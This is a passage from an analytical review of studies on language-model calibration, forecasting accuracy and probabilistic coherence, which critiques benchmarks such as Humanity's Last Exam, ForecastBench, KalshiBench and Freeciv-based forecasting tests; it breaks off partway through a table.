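The range of calibration errors within each group is more informative than the overall trend. The second-place model on the Scale Labs leaderboard has 46.50% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, while the third-place model has 46.44% accuracy and an error of 51. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces some of the leaderboard's figures with model names, identifies the third-place model as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.32% accuracy and an error of 38.

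All three accuracies are within the leaderboard's margin of about two points either way. The bound above limits average confidence to about 67% for the second-place model and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The spread is similar among less accurate models. One model with 21.6% accuracy had a calibration error of 72, and another with 20.3% had an error of 34. This 38-point difference is larger than the average difference between the weakest and strongest groups. Someone who knew only a model's accuracy could guess roughly which group its calibration error belonged to, but could easily be off by 20 points.

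This spread fits the argument from incentives, but the leaderboard can't show that post-training causes it, since the models differ in many other ways.

### When the answer key is wrong

Calibration error is measured against an answer key, so a model that gives the correct answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident if the key is wrong. According to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

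*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews each of the 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution, several models tried the question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions with a fixable flaw, two teams independently proposed repairs and a third group decided on the final version, which added another 1,143. They couldn't resolve the remaining 689 and released them with a note on the expertise required.

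They then ran leading models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. The sums in the last column are the same upper limit on average confidence as before.

| Model | Accuracy, original → corrected | Calibration error, original → corrected | Sum, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 96 → 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 79 → 79 |
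| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 78 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 85 → 85 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 96 → 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 81 → 82 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 93 → 92 |

Zhai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the corrected benchmark gives more reliable confidence estimates. Their table also works as a small natural experiment, because the same models were tested on both versions and only the questions and answer keys changed. Every model's calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points and its accuracy rose by about as much, so the sum of the two changed by at most 1.5 points for any model. The models didn't get better at judging themselves. The effect was larger on questions with a repaired statement or answer, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

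The differences between models remained after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy both times, but their calibration errors were 16 points apart before the correction and 17 points apart after it. Faulty questions make all models look worse calibrated than they are, but they don't explain why some look so much worse than others.

The smaller differences warrant some caution. The audit came from Alibaba, which also develops Qwen. Some of the accuracy gains differ by up to about one point between the paper's text and its table. Before the corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have the same accuracy as each other, both on the full set and on the questions the audit later revised. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

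### Questions that models had already failed

HLE's question selection also inflates calibration error, even where the answer key is right. Questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models got them wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 100 questions, giving 80% confidence to each and getting 80 right. The filter removes those 80 and keeps the 20 that the model got wrong. On the remaining questions, the same model has zero accuracy and 80% confidence, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points. The real filter used several models, and reviewers threw out many of the surviving questions, but it also raised measured calibration error. It may also have kept questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answered one of these correctly would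 be marked wrong.

The filter should most hurt the models that the organisers used for screening. It should hurt later models less, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Some of the fall in calibration error since January 2025 could therefore have happened without any improvement in calibration. The very high errors of the models tested at launch are poor evidence of how overconfident they were on ordinary questions. Comparisons between recent models of equal accuracy are less affected, although the filter may still hurt models more if they resemble the screening models.

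### Differences within one model

The figures so far give one number per model, which can hide large differences between kinds of question. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, tested eight models on five short tasks to look for such differences. In two of the tasks, models had to give their confidence in factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight on one of these (88 out of 100) and lowest on the other (41).

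In the first task, models answer 24 questions, such as how many subway stations New York has, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The score is $100\times(r+1)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and correctness. It measures discrimination, and a model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy gets 50. In the second task, models answer 12 factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The score is $100\times(1-\text{Brier})$, minus up to 20 points if confidence hardly varies and up to 10 if its range is narrow.

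The headline gap of 47 points therefore compares two scales that measure different things, so its size means little. On the second task, the automatic marker accepted 8 of Flash's 12 answers, but two of the four it rejected were correct and differed from the key only in form. Flash wrote "Lord Ismay" instead of "Hastings Ismay" in one and included a physicist's middle initial in the other. Oliveira reports a score of 60 for Flash before the deductions, although the published formula gives about 67 for the answers as marked. Counting the two rejected answers as correct would raise Flash's score to 83, against 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as marked. Most of the remaining gap comes from the deductions, whose thresholds Oliveira set after seeing the data.

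The results do support a narrower finding, that some models' stated confidence hardly varied from question to question. Flash stated a confidence of 100 on eleven of the twelve questions and 95 on the other, and was as sure of its two real mistakes as of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next each gave the same confidence every time. Sonnet averaged about 92 when the marker accepted its answer and 79 when it didn't. Oliveira gives the example of a company that sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence drops below 80. That rule would never have caught an error by Flash on this task, even though Flash's confidence was informative on the subway-type questions.

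The study provides almost no evidence on whether capability predicts calibration. Published MMLU scores correlated at -0.35 with the first task, 0.71 with the second, and 0.64 with an average of four tasks (interval -0.11 to 0.93). With eight models, chance could account for any of these correlations. Oliveira calls the test exploratory and claims no link. Still, the opposite signs for the first two tasks are a warning that two reasonable measures of calibration may relate to capability differently.

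### Developer, date and method

In each of these comparisons, the models differ in more than capability. All 14 models that scored above 25.3% on the Scale Labs leaderboard were added after August 2025, so the strongest models are also more recent. If developers had begun to reward modest confidence during that year, calibration error would have fallen as accuracy rose even if capability had no effect on it. The more capable models also come disproportionately from a few companies with their own post-training methods. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, the sums for the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 are between 78 and 85, while those for Gemini, Qwen and Grok are between 92 and 97. Seven models are too few to tell whether this difference reflects company policy or a few individual releases.

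Test conditions also differ. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 46 on the public leaderboard, which includes questions with images. It had 39.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 40 on the text-only questions, before Zhai and colleagues corrected them. These differences are as large as many of those between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Comparing studies is even harder because they measure confidence differently. Ren and colleagues used probabilities over answer options, HLE uses a confidence that the model writes down, and Oliveira used two confidence scales within one test.

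Accuracy on a single exam is also only a proxy for a capability index. The same answers are used to calculate both accuracy and calibration error, so a run of lucky guesses would raise a model's accuracy and lower its calibration error together. A capability score from other benchmarks would avoid that overlap, but calibration error would still depend on accuracy on the exam.

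## Calibration of forecasts across model families

Exams can have faulty answer keys, and they can be filtered to remove questions that leading models get right. Forecasting questions avoid both problems because nobody knows the answers yet. More capable models are better at predicting whether an event will happen, but in some settings they are worse at predicting how large a quantity will be.

### Yes-or-no events

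ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for the probability of future events. According to Epoch AI, its market questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates its dataset questions from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. Each forecaster receives a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

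More capable models generally forecast better. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, report a correlation of 0.68 between ECI and ForecastBench results among 23 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, a score of 0.117, and Grok 4.20, tested a year later, a score of 0.102 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still 0.017 ahead of the best model.

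By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to relying on the 2024 predictions, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The leading system also searches for current information and combines several models, so its score is weak evidence about any single model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus comparison of models without these additions. In May 2026 those models were approaching the site's crowd forecast but were still far behind its professional forecasters.

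Market questions have a further weakness because entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A model could therefore score well by copying the price. ForecastBench also relies on Brier scores, so it is stronger evidence about forecasting skill than about calibration.

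### Confidence on prediction-market questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) measured calibration directly with KalshiBench, his benchmark of 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October or November 2025. He reported that all five models he tested were overconfident, with an expected calibration error between 0.120 and 0.395.

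The higher ECE figures are probably wrong. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then to give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to 69 questions but gave a probability above 50% for 299. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a "no" with 90% confidence was counted as a 90% probability of "yes". Its published ECE of 0.395 is almost exactly the gap between its average stated number (80%) and the share of questions that resolved "yes" (40%).

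The table compares accuracy with average confidence instead. Nel counts a 20% probability of "yes" as 80% confidence in "no", so the average is nearly the same whichever way a model understood the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Published ECE | "Yes" answers | Stated probabilities above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 |
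| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 72 | 180 |

All five models were still overconfident, and their answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 still has the smallest gap, but it may lead in ECE largely because it followed the instruction. Five models with similar accuracy can't establish a trend with capability. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration is also weak, because it relies on the doubtful ECE and on comparing models from different developers.

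### Scoring a numerical forecast

A yes-or-no forecast is a single probability, but a forecast of a quantity is a whole distribution. Evaluators usually ask for a few quantiles of it. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Pinball loss scores each quantile separately. For a quantile at level $\tau$ with stated value $q$, and an outcome $y$, it is

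$$\text{loss}_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q)&\text{if }y\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y)&\text{if }y<q\end{cases}$$

At the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 for each unit the forecast is above the outcome and 0.9 for each unit it is below. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the outcome has more than a 10% chance of exceeding it, which gives the forecaster a reason to report the percentile honestly.

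If the outcome is 100, a 90th percentile forecast of 1,000 has a loss of $0.1\times900=90$, and one of 300 has a loss of $0.1\times200=20$. If the outcome is 1,000, the first forecast has a loss of 0 and the second has a loss of $0.9\times700=630$.

CRPS combines the losses at every level. *exdqlm* (2026), which documents a statistics package, gives it as twice the integral of pinball loss over all quantile levels:

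$$\text{CRPS}=2\int_0^1\text{loss}_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2dz$$

The second form is the familiar integral of the Brier score, with $F(z)$ as the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$.

A Brier score at a single threshold can miss an error that CRPS penalizes heavily. Suppose both forecasters in the example give a 95% probability that the outcome will exceed 50, and it does. Each has a Brier score of 0.0025 on that question. At a threshold of 500, the first forecaster's 20% probability would still give a Brier score of only 0.04. But a forecaster whose 90th percentile is 1,000 gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding every threshold from 100 to 1,000. Each unit of that range adds at least 0.01 to the CRPS, for a total of at least 9. With a 90th percentile of 100,000, the total would be at least 999. Unlike the Brier score, which can't exceed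 1, CRPS has no upper limit.

### Simulated game worlds

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that this difference can reverse the relationship between capability and forecast quality. The study compared up to 30 models, with ECI scores from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all correlations below, a positive value means that more capable models forecast better.

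Their first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Computer players played each game. The models received a report on the first 60 turns and forecast what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. Some questions asked for five percentiles of a quantity, such as a civilization's treasury. Matching questions asked whether something would happen, such as the treasury exceeding a given amount. Because the games were new, no model could have read about their outcomes.

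The table sets the CRPS results beside the yes-or-no results that Lee and colleagues report for a slightly different set of models.

| Turns ahead | Correlation of ECI with numerical forecast quality (CRPS) | Correlation of ECI with yes-or-no forecast quality (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.67 | +0.63 |
| 150 | -0.36 | +0.29 |
| 180 | -0.32 | +0.46 |
| 210 | -0.42 | +0.56 |

At 210 turns, the interval around the CRPS correlation is -0.72 to -0.02. Merrill and colleagues report a correlation of +0.45 for the yes-or-no questions, across 27 models.

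The two kinds of question differ in format as well as scoring, so they also calculated both scores from the same numerical forecasts. For each quantity and turn, they set a threshold at the median actual outcome, calculated the probability of exceeding it under each forecast, and computed a Brier score. On the four quantities that often fall during a game, more capable models did better by this Brier score (+0.50) but worse by CRPS (-0.51), so changing the scoring rule alone was enough to reverse the sign.

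Those four quantities are treasury, territory, population and number of cities. The other two, number of technologies and overall score, rarely or never show a lasting decline, and their correlations at 210 turns were slightly positive. But the evidence for individual quantities is weak. Only treasury's correlation was statistically significant individually (-0.46), and without treasury the overall correlation at 210 turns weakens to -0.26, which could be due to chance.

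### Growth that stops

A game has too many interacting factors to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model in which infected people pass a disease to susceptible ones and then recover. Cases grow roughly exponentially until an intervention between day 70 and day 149 cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The forecasters saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers from before the intervention. A comparison set had linear growth with a sudden drop.

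They then used real data, again as unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Correlation of ECI with forecast quality (CRPS) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | -0.62 | -0.83 to -0.26 |
| Linear growth with a drop | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | -0.54 | -0.78 to -0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | -0.67 | -0.82 to -0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | -0.59 | -0.82 to -0.25 |
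| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | -0.42 | -0.70 to -0.03 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | -0.41 | -0.69 to -0.03 |

The contrast between the first two rows is the best evidence that a drop alone doesn't cause the reversal. The linear result is null according to one appendix but +0.52 according to another, which also lists +0.70 for a permanent drop. Either way, more capable models don't do worse on linear series. The experiment has no series in which exponential growth continues without a break, so it can't show whether the break is necessary for the reversal.

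The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data have a selection problem, because Merrill and colleagues chose periods in which they knew the trend had broken. Any forecaster who extended the trend would do badly on such a sample, even if extending it was reasonable at the time. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how often models would fail this way in ordinary use. The measles data are better in this respect, because the 1,339 state-level series, from 35 seasons between 1928 and 1962, were not selected for severity. Still, each series begins as cases are rising and continues through the peak and decline, so growth always stops.

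The reversal did not appear in the influenza forecasts. The correlation was +0.14 for modern American surveillance data and +0.22 for historical epidemics, though the latter included only seven models. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to influenza's smaller surges. This is plausible, but influenza cases can also grow exponentially at first, so the explanation adds a condition to the theory.

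### Better coverage, larger errors

Merrill and colleagues trace the reversal to the upper tail of the forecasts. For the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation between ECI and the quality of the 90th percentile dropped from +0.78 at 30 turns to -0.57 at 210. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. They argue that more capable models detect growth more accurately and extrapolate it further, which raises the upper tail but not the lower tail. When growth stops, the 90th percentile is far above the outcome.

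More capable models gave wider ranges, with a correlation of +0.73 between ECI and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the longest game forecasts. So this isn't overconfidence in the usual sense of giving too narrow a range.

Calibration, measured directly, also improved with capability. If a model's 90th percentiles are calibrated, 90% of outcomes should fall below them. Averaged over all models, only 61% did in the longest game forecasts, and 21% for measles at 16 weeks. The upper tails were usually too low, but more capable models came closer to 90%, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54. The size of the errors got worse with capability even as their frequency moved closer to the target, although the paper describes its result as miscalibration of the upper tail.

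A few enormous overshoots can produce this combination. Suppose outcomes are 100 in five cases and 500 in five others. Model A always gives a 90th percentile of 300. Half the outcomes fall below it, and its average pinball loss is 100. Model B gives 600 in nine cases and 100,000 in one case where the outcome is 100. All the outcomes fall below Model B's 90th percentiles, which is closer to the 90% target than Model A's half, but its average loss is 1,024.

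Something similar probably happened with measles. The three Mistral models had average CRPS values of about 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each exceeded 100,000. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the worse scores come from the many ordinary cases in which outcomes stay near the median. That explanation fits the measles data poorly, since about 90% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the forecast median.

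The rank correlation limits how much one extreme model can affect the comparison, but not how much extreme forecasts can affect a model's own average. A logarithmic scale would give those forecasts much less weight. Merrill and colleagues don't report the correlations across developers on such a scale, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain. Their choice of scale is defensible for someone planning hospital capacity, where a forecast that is too high by 100,000 cases could be very expensive, but it is a poor basis for saying that capable models are generally less calibrated.

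Their measles data also show where the scoring rules diverge. They computed Brier scores at 16 weeks for nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55. The losses that make the CRPS correlation negative must therefore come mainly from values beyond most of the actual outcomes. Adding a few moderately high thresholds to a yes-or-no benchmark might not reveal these losses.

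### When the model knows what the numbers are

People rarely ask for a forecast without saying what the numbers represent. Merrill and colleagues tested several prompts that supplied more information. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from -0.49 to +0.39. For housing, naming the city and the price index raised it by 0.86, to above zero. The changes were smaller for measles (0.36) and the artificial epidemics (0.24), and the correlation did not change for hyperinflation.

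The improvement for COVID-19 and housing may come from recall rather than better judgment. A prompt that gives the country and date may let a model recall how the pandemic went there, and one that identifies the data as American house prices in 2005 may let it recall the crash. The measles test left less room for recall because it used one sentence that described the series as the trajectory of a communicable disease, without giving the disease, place or year. Among 23 models, this sentence weakened the correlation from -0.50 to -0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from -0.49 to -0.39 at 12 weeks. A general warning that the trend might not continue weakened the housing result but had little effect on COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

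Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation failures. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models about the 12 episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices after 1989, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but then gave a median forecast about seven million times the eventual value.

### Developer, size and post-training

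When Merrill and colleagues adjusted for developer, the correlation for the four game quantities strengthened from -0.51 to -0.76. Among ten OpenAI models it was -0.80 ($p=0.008$). Among five Anthropic models it was -0.82, but with so few models that isn't significant ($p=0.13$).

The argument that post-training stays roughly constant within a developer's line of models is hard to accept for OpenAI, whose ten models run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and include several trained to reason at length. Comparing models from the same developer removes differences between companies but leaves large differences between generations.

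The sign stayed negative when any one developer's models were excluded, and when only one model was kept from each of 16 release lines. The measles result depends more on the choice of models. Without the three Mistral models, two of which were the same model under different names, the correlation at 16 weeks falls from -0.40 to -0.20, a value that chance could easily produce.

Merrill and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open-weight models. They tested the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), each before and after post-training. Every model continued the same 100 artificial epidemics and 100 series of linear growth, ten times each, and the spread of the ten continuations was its forecast. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 steps.

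| Model | Epidemics | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Greater size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the loss on the typical series but raised it at least tenfold on 41% of series. In the larger model, it raised the loss that much on 63% of series. Forecasts of linear growth showed none of these effects, and the epidemic forecasts had not yet worsened at 16 steps.

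The experiment shows that the effect can arise within one family, but its setting is unusual. The post-trained models received bare numbers without the chat format they were trained on, and some continuations reached absurd values. Even with the most extreme tenth of series at each end discarded, the average loss for the larger post-trained model was $3.6\times10^{16}$, although the simulated populations never exceeded a million. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show which part made the forecasts worse.

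### How far the result extends

The main limit on the game results is the small number of games. Lee and colleagues describe 11 worlds, with several civilizations in each, so the roughly 330 numerical questions at each horizon come from the same few histories. The published intervals account for the choice of models but treat the questions as fixed. If they also accounted for variation between games, the interval that ends at -0.02 could well include zero. The measles intervals have the same limitation, but the measles sample is much larger.

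The results may also depend on how much the models reasoned. The game forecasts used each model's default setting, but in nearly all the time-series tests Merrill and colleagues set reasoning to its lowest level. They consider this conservative because the game correlation was stronger (-0.56) among the 11 models that reasoned by default, though with so few models that difference is uncertain. When they reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, errors at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed, but GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks. This check covered only three models and one disease, so it doesn't establish whether extended reasoning would change the results for housing or hyperinflation.

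The panel also stops at an ECI of 155, below the leading models of mid-2026, and there seems to be no independent replication. The nearest study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026), also asked models for quantiles in Freeciv, but it scored some quantities on a logarithmic scale and didn't repeat the test of capability against CRPS. It found that most of its 11 models could predict whether a change to the game would raise or lower a quantity, but badly misjudged the size of the effect. In the main setting, nine scored below -0.3 on a scale where predicting no effect scores 0, and the models shifted their forecasts about as much for irrelevant changes as for real ones.

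A test on real events may come soon. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill, Lee and Karger work, planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Those questions would cover many quantities, none of them chosen for being about to stop growing.

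## Coherence of probability judgments across models

Researchers can test forecasts for contradictions without waiting for the outcomes, which they need to measure calibration. More capable models often look more coherent on these tests. However, the main studies compare coherence with model size or accuracy instead of a capability index, and their results depend heavily on which rule of probability they test.

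### Human-like errors in early models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Each model gave separate probabilities for A, for B and for combinations of the two. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent, for example:

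$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$
$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The results resembled a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with as many terms added as subtracted, like $Z_1$, averaged near zero. Sums with one more term added than subtracted, like $Z_3$, were too high, and those with two more were even higher.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which the judge pulls every underlying probability $\theta$ towards 0.5:

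$$\text{stated probability}=(1-2c)\,\theta+c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.4 for cold, 0.2 for both and 0.7 for at least one. The stated probabilities are then 0.50, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.66. Three of the four are distorted, but $Z_1=0.50+0.42-0.26-0.66=0$. Comparing a statement with its negation wouldn't reveal the distortion either, because 0.42 for cold and 0.58 for no cold sum to 1. Cold without rain also has an underlying probability of 0.2 and a stated probability of 0.26, so $Z_3=0.50+0.26-0.66=0.10$. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also show it, in a more extreme form.

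In both the GPT and the LLaMA series, the larger model deviated less from zero, though no model was fully coherent. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend. The models also had to answer with only a number and no reasoning, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) caution in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that such a failure may reflect how the question was asked more than a lack of ability.

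Dice give a cleaner test because their true probabilities are known. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Google's small Gemma-2-9b model for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events and their complements. Each pair of probabilities should sum to one, but the sums were off by 0.13 on average, although the answers correlated at 0.80 with the true values. Dividing each pair by its sum removed almost all the incoherence but slightly raised the answers' mean squared error, from 0.060 to 0.065.

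That is consistent with the earlier point that removing incoherence can always lower squared error, because the result depends on the method of correction. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and a model gives 0.9 and 0.3, dividing each answer by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.045. Subtracting 0.1 from each answer instead lowers it to 0.020.

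### Contradictions as an arbitrageur's profit

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that acting on a set of probabilities can guarantee a betting loss if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes the size of the largest guaranteed loss as a continuous measure of incoherence in language models.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already built a test on the same idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A trader may change any of the forecaster's probabilities. Changing one from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\log(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\log\big((1-p)/(1-p_0)\big)$ if it doesn't. The incoherence score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

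For the forecaster who gives 0.7 to a flood and 0.6 to no flood, the trader's best move is to change these probabilities to 0.555 and 0.445. The trader then earns $\log(0.555/0.7)+\log(0.555/0.4)=0.095$ if the river floods, and the same amount if it doesn't. The logarithms make the profit larger for contradictions near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation allow a profit of only 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 allow 0.057, even though both pairs miss summing to one by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a violation.

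The study tested forecasters based on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. It compared their incoherence under ten rules with their Brier scores. One set of questions came from forecasting sites and the other from news articles. In this table, a positive correlation means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
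|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| $P(A\text{ and }B)$ is within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A statement and its negation sum to one | 0.60 | -0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | -0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

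Only the rules about conditional probabilities and conjunctions predicted accuracy well on both sets. The negation rule, which is the easiest to test, predicted accuracy fairly well on one set, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the other. The results also depend on how coherence is scored. A second measure uses the distance between the answers and those of a coherent forecaster who draws random samples. With this measure, the correlation for the law of total probability on forecasting sites rises from 0.20 to 0.77.

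For comparison, error rates on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Coherence therefore predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as this capability benchmark did. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of coherence's predictive power to better models being both more coherent and more accurate, and they warn that their selection of forecasters was limited. They also excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so the correlations apply only to reasonably competent ones.

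Capable models could still be incoherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, violated the negation rule on 58% of pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of pairs from the news. Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and replacing its answers with the arbitrageur's prices. The repaired forecasts were more coherent on the rules used for the repair, but they were not reliably more coherent on other rules or more accurate. Optimising a model for a few coherence tests could therefore weaken the correlation between coherence and accuracy.

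### Inferring a hidden cause

In October 2026, Potash tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that would average over possible explanations, prompted the work. Each item includes a latent variable, an unstated fact that the model has to infer from evidence.

One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three sources have reported on the plant, one predicting closure and two, including the Vigoum Gazette, predicting that it will stay open. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record. The latent variable is whether the Gazette is careful. A perfect reasoner would give the plant an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, because a careful source's report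 that the plant will stay open counts for more. The Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful, so

$$P(\text{closes})=0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate request, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. If $D$ is the value implied by the model's other answers, the residual is the difference between its direct answer and $D$ in log-odds:

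$$r=\log\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)}-\log\frac{D}{1-D}$$

A model that answered 0.40 directly but got the other four probabilities right would have a residual of 0.41. Potash kept only items with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 to avoid trivial passes.

A large residual can arise because the model's judgments conflict or because its answers vary with the wording. Potash therefore put some of the items in three wordings. Suppose the residuals on one item are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They vary little and stay well above zero, so the incoherence is persistent. Residuals of -0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 average zero, so they indicate only unstable answers. Over $n$ items with average residuals $\bar r_i$ and a variance between wordings of $\sigma^2$, the persistent part is

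$$\text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}\Big)}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. An asterisk in the table marks a persistent residual whose 95% interval excludes zero. Tokens are the word fragments that providers use to measure how much a model reasons.

| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Correlation of residual with error, within the model | Reasoning tokens per answer |
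|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
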